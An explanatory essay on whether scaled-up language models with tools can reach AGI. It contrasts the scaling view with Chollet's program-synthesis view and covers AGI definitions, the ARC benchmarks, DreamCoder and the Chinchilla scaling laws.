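# Will scaled-up language models with tools reach AGI? The scaling view and the program-synthesis view

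## The question, the rival definitions and the terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a hypothetical AI system with roughly the breadth of human ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Several large companies are trying to build one, mostly by enlarging language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and training them for longer. Some researchers expect this to work if the models can also run code, search the web and keep notes. Others, best known among them the AI researcher François Chollet, hold that a general system must build new programs for new problems, and that enlarging the models does not by itself give them this ability.

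Whether scaled-up language models with tools will reach AGI depends on what "AGI" and "scaling" mean. "AGI" has several definitions in serious use, and one system can satisfy some of them and fail others. "Scaling" covers at least three ways of spending money on computing, with different costs and returns. Two people who disagree about whether scaling has stalled may both be right if they have different kinds of spending in mind.

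### The vocabulary

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Almost all current ones are neural networks, made of layers of simple units with adjustable connections between them. The strengths of those connections, along with some other learned numbers, are the model's parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. Training changes the parameters, but afterwards they normally stay fixed, so the model can use new information from a conversation only while that information is in its input text.

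Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the most expensive. It adjusts the model's parameters a little at a time to improve its predictions on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones, and training adjusts the parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the results automatically, so the model can make far more attempts than human graders could mark.

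Compute, short for computational resources, means chips, the software that runs them, and data centres. Researchers often measure it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to Bengio and colleagues.

A tool is something outside the model that it can call on, such as a calculator, a search engine or an interpreter that runs the code the model writes. The harness is the software around the model that controls which tools it has, what information it keeps from one step to the next, and what happens when its history grows too long to fit in its input. Many authors use "scaffolding" to mean much the same thing. An agent is a model whose harness lets it pursue a goal over many steps.

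The harness can greatly affect a model's score. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Chollet's benchmarks, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on a set of unfamiliar interactive games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored at best 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. It scored up to 99.9 percent when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning and compressed its long history. The two setups differed in how they handled memory, and neither gave the model a code interpreter. A score therefore measures a model together with its harness, and separating their contributions requires a further experiment.

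Program synthesis means finding a program that fits given examples or a specification. Suppose the examples show the list 3, 1, 2 becoming 1, 2, 3 and the list 9, 4 becoming 4, 9. A synthesiser tries combinations of basic operations until it finds one that reproduces every example, here "sort in ascending order", and then applies it to new lists. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) contrasts the method with ordinary machine learning, which needs a lot of data. Program synthesis can work from a handful of examples, but the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with program length. With 50 basic operations, there are about 6 million sequences of four steps and about 39 trillion sequences of eight.

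### Three things called scaling

The oldest meaning of "scaling" is larger pretraining runs, with more text, parameters and compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates that pretraining compute grew roughly a hundredfold at each step from OpenAI's GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. That is about a millionfold increase over the three steps. People who said in 2020 or 2022 that scale would lead to AGI generally meant this kind of scaling.

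Scaling can also mean more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1, which came out in 2024, had practised writing out long chains of intermediate steps before it answered, and its results improved as this practice went on. The gains follow a curve with a ceiling. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the share of tasks solved, R, after an amount of compute C as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

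Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches as compute increases. B determines how steeply the curve climbs, and C_mid is the compute at which half of the possible gain has been reached. Training methods can differ in ceiling as well as speed, so a method that does better in a small run may do worse in a large one.

The remaining kind of scaling, called test-time or inference scaling, happens after training, while the model is answering, and doesn't change the model's parameters. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) divides it into longer reasoning, more attempts in parallel, and more turns, in which the model gets the outcome of one attempt before it makes the next. Teams of agents that split up a job and check one another's work combine all three.

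Ord has tried to compare the three by estimating how much of each would match a pretraining run 100 times larger. Ord calls the figures an educated guess.

| Kind of scaling | What grows | When the developer pays | Increase needed to match 100 times more pretraining, on Ord's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text, parameters, compute | Once, in training | 100-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | Practice on scored tasks | Once, in training | About 1,000,000-fold |
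| Computation while answering | Length of reasoning, attempts, agents | At every use | About 1,000-fold |

The reinforcement-learning figure is based largely on two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics competition for school students, 100 times more computation while answering raised the score from about 20 to about 80 percent, whereas 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to about 66 percent. Ord argues that the extra training was still worth its cost at first because it started from almost nothing, so a tenfold increase might add a tenth to the total cost of training. This advantage ends once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, and Ord thought in November 2025 that the leading companies were close to this point.

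The research group Epoch AI disputed part of this in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It noted that the slopes come from few data points and that a better training method can change them. In one comparison, at much lower compute, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Epoch also estimated that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, so an answer that is prohibitively expensive today may be cheap in two years. These are good reasons not to rely on the million-fold figure, but the distinction still holds, since Epoch agrees that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer and costlier answers.

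Ord regards the computation a model does while answering as a way of giving it more time rather than making it more intelligent. Whether extra time should count towards AGI depends on how AGI is defined.

### Two definitions of AGI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The ARC Prize Foundation defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's definition is about what a system can do, while the foundation's is about how it learns to do it.

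Suppose a company trains a model on millions of worked examples from each of a thousand occupations, until the model can keep accounts, review contracts, settle insurance claims and write routine software without supervision, and better than the people who now do these jobs. If those occupations make up most economically valuable work, the system is AGI by OpenAI's definition. Then a government replaces its tax code. A human accountant reads the new rules, works through a dozen cases and is competent within a week. The system keeps making mistakes until the company collects another million examples and retrains it. Because the system cannot learn the new rules from a dozen cases, as the accountant did, it fails the ARC Prize definition, however many occupations the company adds.

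The foundation draws the line there because skill at a task depends heavily on prior knowledge and practice. A developer with unlimited data can "buy" as much skill as it likes, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* puts it, which hides how well the system copes with anything new. Knoop and Chollet compare skill to a road network, which connects only the places somebody has already connected, and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect new ones. In their view, the belief that deep learning (training large neural networks) will scale to AGI assumes a definition of AGI based on skill.

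A defender of OpenAI's wording could answer that work keeps changing, so a system that cannot learn on the job would soon fall behind people at much of it. In practice, the two definitions might then cover the same systems. This is plausible for occupations that change quickly and have left few records. It is less plausible where a rich company can retrain its system every month, which is the case the foundation has in mind.

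Both definitions are less exact than they look. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that OpenAI's does not specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means. OpenAI has also used another wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", in *Our vision for the future of AGI*. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) restates the mission of making AGI benefit humanity but does not define the term. After OpenAI's president suggested in September 2026 that an "AGI era" had begun, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asked which humans the company meant, smarter at what, and with the help of which tools and memory (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

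The ARC Prize Foundation's definition leaves "efficiently" vague. The foundation separates efficiency in experience, meaning how many actions a system needs to master a game, from efficiency in cost. A system might need fewer moves than a person and still spend far more money on each game. People and language models also bring different prior experience to a new puzzle, and it is not obvious how to compare a childhood with training on a large part of the internet.

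*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) divides definitions the same way, into those about doing and those about learning or adapting. It credits the learning definitions with an obvious measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, whereas the doing definitions lead to an ever longer list of benchmarks. But it rejects definitions of either kind that take people as the model of generality, because human cognition is itself specialised. Chollet concedes that human cognition is general only in a limited sense. This objection weakens the case for the word "general" more than the case for comparing machines with people, since one can ask whether a machine learns as efficiently as a person without assuming that a person can learn everything.

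Another definition, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), compares AI with a well-educated individual on separate cognitive abilities and excludes economic value. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows how much the choice of definition matters. It checks one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on cognitive testing and on skill acquisition did not, and the economic ones could not settle it without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results may not hold for the systems of late 2026, though the finding that definitions disagree on the same evidence is more likely to last.

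### Four positions

With the terms fixed, the main views on how to reach AGI come down to four:

- Scale is enough: larger pretraining runs, with more reinforcement learning and more computation while answering, will produce AGI without any basically new method.
- Scale plus tools is enough: the model supplies knowledge and judgement, and code interpreters, search engines and stored notes make up for what it does badly or cannot remember.
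- Learned models must be joined to program search: a neural network can guess which programs are promising, but the system must build and test explicit programs to deal with problems it has never met.
- A different kind of learning is needed: neither larger models nor a search procedure added to them will do, because the system has to go on learning from its own experience after its training has ended.

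In 2024 Knoop and Chollet wrote that most of the industry believed in scale. They themselves favoured program search, and the first goal of Ndea, the laboratory they later founded, is "to merge deep learning with program synthesis". The case for a different kind of learning also has support outside their circle. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, drew up 2030 scenarios for Bengio and colleagues. In one, progress slows because developers struggle with continual learning, a system's ability to keep acquiring skills and knowledge while in use. In a scenario with faster progress, developers overcome that limit by either extending existing methods or finding new ones.

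The positions overlap. A language model that writes a short program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is using a tool, but it is also searching for a program that fits the evidence, which is what Chollet said was missing. If such a system succeeds at something new, believers in tools and believers in program search can both count the result as evidence for their view. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time, either by testing the same model with and without the interpreter or by putting a larger model in an unchanged harness.

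## 2019: Chollet's measure of intelligence and the case for program synthesis

The case for program synthesis began with a criticism of how AI researchers measured progress. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), who then worked at Google, argued that they were wrong to count a system that did one task very well, such as playing Go or labelling photographs, as a step towards general intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation's definition of AGI is based on the paper's distinction between skill and efficient learning.

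Chollet's extreme example of skill gained from data is a hash table, a data structure that stores answers and looks each one up by its key. Suppose a developer records a good move for every position in a game and has the program treat very similar positions alike. The program plays well, and if it makes mistakes the developer can record more positions, but it is still no closer to playing a different game.

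Chollet wanted to measure generalisation, and he distinguished degrees of it. An image classifier generalises locally when it labels new photographs of the kind it trained on. A system generalises broadly when it handles situations that its developer could not have foreseen.

### The formal definition

How efficiently a system acquires skill depends, on Chollet's definition, on what it knew at the start, how much it learned from experience, and how far it had to go beyond that experience. He makes this exact with algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For any task, take the shortest program that performs it at the required level of skill. The terms of the definition are fractions of that program's length:

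- Priors (P): the part of the solution that the system already contains before it starts training.
- Experience (E): the relevant new information that the system gets from training. Repeating an example it has already absorbed adds nothing.
- Generalisation difficulty (GD): the part of the solution still missing from the shortest program that does perfectly in the training situations.

Intelligence is then

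I = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the required skill level and w is the weight the evaluator gives the task. The sum runs over the courses of training C that bring the system to that level, with each term multiplied by the probability p(C) of that course.

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long and the training situations leave 600 of those bits undetermined, so GD is 0.6. One system starts with 100 relevant bits and gains 200 in training, so it scores 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. Another starts with 700 relevant bits written in by its developer and gains the same 200, so it scores 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. Both perform the task equally well, but the system with less built in counts as three times as intelligent. The hash table scores zero if its training covers every situation in the test, because the shortest program that handles the training then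 also handles the test, which makes GD zero.

Nobody can calculate I for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an arbitrary task. The formula is more useful as a list of what a fair test has to control. It counts only information and leaves out money, energy and computing time, although Chollet mentions these as possible additions. The omission matters in practice. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on Chollet's benchmarks, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold.

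One can also accept the measure without believing that it covers all of intelligence. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker praises Chollet's definition but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it, and regards efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence.

### The first ARC benchmark

Chollet published the definition alongside a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task is a puzzle on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, usually about three, in which the same hidden rule turns the input into the output. It then gets a new input and has to produce the whole output grid, with the right size and every cell correct. A grid can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and each cell can be any of ten colours, so the largest grids can be filled in 10⁹⁰⁰ ways.

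The design follows the formula. To limit experience, each task has its own rule and only a handful of examples. To keep generalisation difficulty high, Chollet held back part of the set, so that neither the system nor its developer could prepare for those particular puzzles. To make priors comparable, the tasks need no language and no knowledge of the world beyond what psychologists call core knowledge, most of which children have before the age of four. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, describe its four parts:

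- objects, which hold together, touch and block one another
- goals, such as finding the shortest way through a maze
- numbers, including counting, sorting by size and simple addition
- geometry, such as rotation, reflection, copying and drawing lines

The original release had 400 training tasks and 600 evaluation tasks (400 public and 200 private), and it allowed three attempts at each test grid. The later version allows two. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) lists its tasks as 400 easier public ones for training, 400 harder public ones for evaluation, 100 private ones, and 100 "semi-private" ones. The semi-private set is for testing commercial models that run on their owners' computers, since the puzzles have to be sent to those computers and might then leak.

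Chollet expected people to find most of the tasks easy, but for some years there was little evidence of this. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, cites a 2021 study in which online workers scored about 84 percent on 40 tasks from the training set, probably more than they would have scored on the harder sets. Chollet and colleagues report that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent. They also cite a larger study in which, for 99 percent of the public evaluation tasks, at least one of ten online workers found the solution. That is a good sign that the puzzles are fair, but it is much easier for at least one of ten people to solve a task than for an average person to solve it.

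### From a puzzle to a program

Here is a small puzzle in the ARC style. Each digit is a colour and 0 is the black background.

```
      Example 1                Example 2                  Test
  input      output        input      output        input      output
 2 0 3 3    0 0 3 3       4 0 4 0    4 0 4 0       6 0 1 0       ?
 0 0 3 0    0 0 3 0       0 0 7 7    0 0 0 0       0 1 0 6
 2 0 0 0    0 0 0 0       4 0 0 4    4 0 0 4       1 0 1 0
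```

The first example fits several rules: keep colour 3, keep the colour with the higher number, or keep the largest connected shape. The second example rules out all three, because it has no 3, keeps 4 rather than 7, and erases its largest connected shape, the pair of 7s. One rule that fits both examples is to keep the most common colour, ignoring the background, and erase everything else.

A domain-specific language for such puzzles is a short list of operations on grids. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee built one in which two operations are enough here. One, topCol, takes a grid and returns its most common colour. The other, filterCol, takes a grid and a colour and erases all the other colours. The program is

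output = filterCol(input, topCol(input))

On the test input, topCol returns 1 because colour 1 fills four cells and colour 6 fills two. The answer therefore keeps the four 1s in place and is black everywhere else.

In the 2019 paper, Chollet outlined a program-synthesis solver for ARC. Its developer would first write a language able to express the solution to any ARC puzzle. For each puzzle, the solver would then generate programs that reproduce all the examples, reusing pieces that had worked on earlier puzzles. It would rank these programs by simplicity or by similarity to earlier solutions, and run the top three on the test input. Chollet warned that the simplest program that fits the examples would not always be the right one.

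### Why the search explodes

Program synthesis is difficult because there are so many possible programs. A language of 100 operations allows a million three-step chains (100³) and a trillion six-step chains (100⁶). For a single puzzle, a computer that tests a million programs a second would need one second to test every three-step chain, eleven and a half days for six steps, and over 300 years for eight. *Lockdown Project*, a hobbyist's account of an attempt on ARC, describes a program that bred and mutated candidate solutions. Even with a small language, it sometimes missed answers only three or four steps long.

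Making the language larger or smaller does not solve the problem. Some puzzles have no solution in a language with too few operations, but if there are too many, the search runs out of time before it reaches the solution. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee take Python, a general-purpose language, as the extreme case. Python can express a solution to every ARC task, but a blind search would almost never find one, and it might return programs that merely print the example answers.

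A trained neural network could shorten the search by using the puzzle to narrow the choices at each step. If it leaves only five plausible operations per step, the number of six-step programs falls from a trillion to 15,625 (5⁶), which the same computer can test in about a sixtieth of a second. But the network has to be very reliable. If it keeps the right operation 95 percent of the time at each step, the right program survives all six steps only about 74 percent of the time.

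The program that won the first public ARC competition, in 2020, searched without such a guide. Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as icecuber, wrote its 142 operations by hand. The program applied them to the input grids, then to the results, and kept all the intermediate grids as pieces. If no piece matched the example outputs exactly, it stacked pieces to get as close as it could. It solved about 20 percent of the private tasks without any machine learning. No entry based on deep learning scored above 1 percent, and GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year, scored zero on the public evaluation tasks when prompted directly.

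Chollet had predicted that program synthesis would win, and it did. But icecuber's program showed little of what he meant by intelligence. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee ran it on the public evaluation tasks, where it solved 160 of 400, twice its rate on the private ones. They think this is partly because Wind designed its operations after solving 100 of those public tasks by hand. In terms of the formula, much of the program's skill came from priors that a person had put in.

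The competition also exposed a weakness in the benchmark. Chollet and colleagues pooled all the 2020 entries and found that 49 percent of the private tasks had been solved by at least one team, and that all those teams had used some form of brute-force search. They concluded that a large part of ARC-AGI-1 was not a useful measure of progress towards AGI.

### Two kinds of abstraction

In the 2024 talk by Knoop and Chollet, Chollet gave a more general reason for joining neural networks to program search. He divided abstraction, the step from particular cases to something they share, into two kinds. Value-centric abstraction compares things by a continuous measure of distance. A network that has seen many cats can recognise a new cat because the new one lies close to the others in the network's internal space. Program-centric abstraction compares the structure of things and requires an exact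 match. A programmer may notice that the code for adding up prices has the same structure as the code for adding up weights, and replace both with a single function, even if they look different on the surface.

Chollet said that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, were very good at the value-centric kind and badly suited to the other. Program search has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It gives exact results from a few examples but provides no guidance on where to search. People use both kinds, as when a chess player chooses a few lines of play by intuition and then calculates them exactly.

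Chollet proposed using a network's quick, approximate judgements to keep the search small. He compared this to using a map of the Paris metro. Trying every sequence of stations takes a long time, but with a map a traveller can see roughly which direction to go and check only a few routes. For ARC, a network could learn a map of grids, with similar grids close together. A line drawn from the input to the output would pass near other grids, which would suggest the intermediate steps of a program. Alternatively, the network could learn a map of the programs themselves. Networks could also be used earlier, to turn raw perception into the discrete objects that a program handles.

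By 2025 Chollet had added a memory to his proposal, in the form of a library of reusable pieces of code. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes his plan for a system that works like a programmer. It would use a network to suggest which pieces suit a new problem, then assemble them by search. After solving a problem, it would add any useful new pieces to the library, so that later problems took fewer steps.

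### DreamCoder, an early attempt

A system with these parts already existed. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a program that learns its own library and its own guide, and reports applications in eight domains. It alternates between a waking phase and two kinds of sleep:

- Awake, it tries to solve a set of tasks by testing programs in its current language, starting with the ones it rates as simplest.
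- In abstraction sleep, it compares the programs that worked, finds pieces that several of them share, and adds those pieces to the language as new operations.
- In dreaming sleep, it writes random programs and runs them to make up puzzles with known solutions, then trains a neural network on these to predict which operations a puzzle needs.

Starting from a few basic list operations, DreamCoder learned to find the largest element and eventually to sort. The library helps by shortening programs. If DreamCoder turns a recurring sequence of three operations into a single new one, a six-step program that contains the sequence needs only four steps. In the 100-operation language, the search shrinks from a trillion programs to about 104 million.

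Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted DreamCoder to ARC with a language of 77 operations and gave it an hour of processor time per task. It solved 70 of the 400 training tasks and 18 of the 400 public evaluation tasks. Icecuber's hand-written program solved 209 of the training tasks and 160 of the evaluation tasks.

In their further tests, the neural guide nearly doubled the number of training tasks solved in a fixed time and cut the number of programs tried before a solution by a factor of about ten. The learned library added only a few tasks, possibly because the powerful operations the authors had already supplied left little to discover. A tenfold reduction is useful, but the example with five operations per step needs a 64-million-fold reduction. For a three-step program, a guide can achieve a tenfold reduction by ruling out slightly more than half of the operations at each step.

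That guide also made its predictions once per puzzle, before the search began, and did not use the grids the search produced. Chollet and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet tried using a specialist network to steer every branch of a program search on ARC, and they expected it to do well. In 2020, the proposal had a sound argument and a working example in simpler domains, but on ARC the best guide was still a person writing operations by hand.

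### What failure on ARC shows

Chollet took the failure of neural networks on ARC as evidence that they lack the ability to put together a new program for a new problem. For language models, a more ordinary explanation could be the input format. They receive each grid as a string of digits, row after row, in which two cells that touch vertically may be 30 digits apart. A person who had to solve the puzzles in that form might do badly too.

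Bober-Irizar and Banerjee offer some evidence on this. They gave language models each puzzle in its original form and also rotated and transposed, so that columns became rows. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, went from solving 59 of 400 training tasks to 85, and from 15 of 400 evaluation tasks to 32. Other models gained as much or more in proportion. But the models also had three guesses instead of one, so the change of layout can't explain the whole gain. Even then, GPT-4 failed on 92 percent of the evaluation tasks, and most of that failure remains unexplained.

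*Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) also suggests that presentation matters. In its experiment, a network answered several transformed copies of each puzzle, turned the answers back to the original orientation, and took a vote. This raised its score on the private tasks 2.6-fold. Adjusting the network's weights on each puzzle's own examples raised the score a further threefold. The second gain is evidence against the view that deep learning cannot handle new puzzles at all, but it fits Chollet's view that a system has to change itself to meet a new task.

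Too little training data may also explain the 1 percent scores of 2020. *Lockdown Project* counted only about 2,500 pairs of grids in the public data, far too few to train a network in the usual way. Chollet could reply that needing so much data is the fault he set out to measure, since people manage with three examples. But those people had already spent years seeing and handling objects. Chollet meant ARC to make priors equal, with the 400 training tasks supplying the core knowledge. If a network cannot learn from 400 puzzles what a child learns in four years, its low score may reflect missing priors more than inefficient learning.

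Chollet and Knoop answered the point about vision in their 2024 talk. Knoop said ARC is better thought of as a programming test, where the task is to turn one array of numbers into another. Chollet pointed to failures on tasks without grids. Language models could decode a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet, but only for shifts common in online examples. They could also correctly answer how many sisters Alice's brother has, given the numbers of Alice's brothers and sisters, but not when those numbers were unusual. He argued that their performance depends entirely on how familiar a task is, and that this is an intrinsic limitation of all deep learning.

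The cipher is a good answer to the objection about vision, because the task is plain text and a model that had learned the general rule would handle any shift. It is much weaker evidence for an intrinsic limitation, because it covers only the models of 2024. Reasoning models have since come close to saturating ARC-AGI-1, as *PotARCin* (2026) notes, so systems built around neural networks can solve these puzzles. Chollet attributes the change to systems that adapt while they answer, and he no longer bases his case on ARC-AGI-1.

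*PotARCin* asks whether a model that produces the right grid has acquired a rule it can reuse on closely related problems. In the small puzzle above, a solver that kept the largest connected shape would get the first example right with the wrong rule. Aguilera Briones objects to the whole approach because even a solver that always finds the right rule might only be good at this kind of puzzle. Chollet had listed the same weakness in 2019, noting that nobody had yet established that success on ARC predicts success at anything else.

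## 2019 to 2022: scaling laws and the case that scale is enough

Wind's hand-written operations won the 2020 ARC competition. A year earlier, the computer scientist Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had argued that hand-built methods eventually lose to general methods that can use more computation. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research, with examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and concluded that the general methods had won by a large margin. In Sutton's account, researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay the same, which makes their own knowledge of a problem look like the only way to improve a program. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years a general method that uses more computation overtakes the hand-built one.

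Sutton also warned against building in simple ideas about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, a list close to the core knowledge that Chollet chose for ARC. The two don't quite contradict each other, since Chollet listed these priors to make a test fair and Sutton was discussing how to build a system. The essay didn't favour language models in particular, and Sutton later criticised them. Chess programs won largely by search, so a program synthesiser that found its own operations would also have fitted the essay's lesson. But in 2020, large neural networks trained on text were the general method that was visibly improving with more computation.

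### Loss and the first scaling laws

Pretraining has a built-in measure of progress called loss. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) a probability. The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is 0.69, and if it was one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. The model's loss on a text is the average over all its tokens. A loss of 1.94 is about what a model would get if it always split its probability equally among seven tokens, one of which was correct. This equivalent number of tokens is called the perplexity.

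In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss falls as a power law when developers add parameters, data or compute, which means that every tenfold increase cuts the loss by the same percentage. They built on work from 2017, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) also credits. Developers could therefore train a few small models and use the results to estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it.

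### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

OpenAI's GPT-3 followed the same year, with 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Its most surprising ability was few-shot learning. Given 10 to 100 solved examples of a task in its input, the model would do the next one without any change to its parameters. More examples usually improved the results, and larger models benefited more from them.

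The essayist Gwern Branwen (2020) argued in *The scaling hypothesis* that neural networks keep absorbing data and compute, and that they generalise better and show new abilities as their problems get harder. Branwen had earlier found the theoretical argument for this unconvincing, because many algorithms can solve any problem in principle but some of them need a computer bigger than the universe. Learning to reason from text might have taken more text than exists, or the models might have been too small to pick up more than surface patterns. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because the method had worked, at a cost of a few million dollars.

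The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, set out the enthusiasts' argument step by step in order to find its weak point. It needs three inferences:

- Loss keeps falling as developers add compute and data.
- Lower loss brings broader ability, and quickly enough to matter.
- Broader ability adds up to AGI.

nost expected loss to keep falling, and agreed that a model which understood every pattern in its text would have a large share of all human abilities. The doubt was about speed. If a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times more compute, the argument matters a great deal. If it takes a 1 followed by a hundred zeros, the argument has no practical importance.

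### Whether loss keeps falling

The most detailed evidence on loss came from the AI laboratory DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted one formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in training.
- E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The fitted value was 1.69.
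- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

The team then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, the result is

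L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the larger model needs a hundred times the compute. That halves the part of the loss that can still fall, from about 0.25 to about 0.12, and lowers perplexity from about 7.0 to 6.1. A perfect predictor would reach 5.4. Another hundredfold increase in compute would halve the remaining reducible loss again. The formula doesn't predict which abilities come with these seemingly small gains. nost raised the possibility that most of what people mean by AGI depends on the last tiny reduction in loss before it reaches E.

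The formula also showed that developers had been dividing their compute poorly between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised making a model 5.5 times larger, with only 1.8 times as much text, for every tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier team's use of one training schedule for runs of every length, which understated how well short runs could do. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. By the formula, its loss was about 1.99, of which 0.05 came from its limited size and 0.25 from its limited training text. Chinchilla used about the same compute to train a quarter of the parameters on more than four times the text, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test.

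The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.35, B = 2,085 and β = 0.37. The DeepMind team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. With the new constants, unrounded, the two losses in the example become about 1.97 and 1.89, so the hundredfold increase brings roughly 30 percent less improvement than it did with the published ones. The practical advice still holds, because both the new fit and the tests by Schaeffer and colleagues put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter.

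Scaling laws are less reliable when extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute grows between the models used to fit it and the model being predicted. The experiments of 2020 and 2022 were strong evidence that loss falls smoothly with scale, but weaker evidence for any exact loss at a hundred times the compute.

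### Data and money

If text has to grow as fast as the model, text can run out. Hoffmann and colleagues projected what a well-balanced model of each size would need:

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 175 billion (GPT-3's size) | 3.7 trillion | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

GPT-3 had been trained on 0.3 trillion tokens. The DeepMind team expected larger datasets to help only if their quality was high. Its training runs made less than one full pass through the data, so the formula gave little guidance on what would happen if developers had to repeat text.

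Money was the other limit. If GPT-3 cost a few million dollars to train, then at constant prices a hundredfold increase in compute would cost a few hundred million, and another hundredfold increase would cost tens of billions. Cheaper computing reduces these costs, as Sutton expected, but companies have increased training compute much faster than prices have fallen. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, estimates that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, or roughly a hundredfold every three years. Much of that growth came from bigger budgets.

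As of late 2026, the highest estimate in that database is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or about 3,000 times what GPT-3 needed. Training compute has not risen steadily. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, in February 2025, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says it was widely seen as a disappointment. Epoch AI believes that its successor, GPT-5, used less training compute, partly because OpenAI was getting better returns from the stages after pretraining. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

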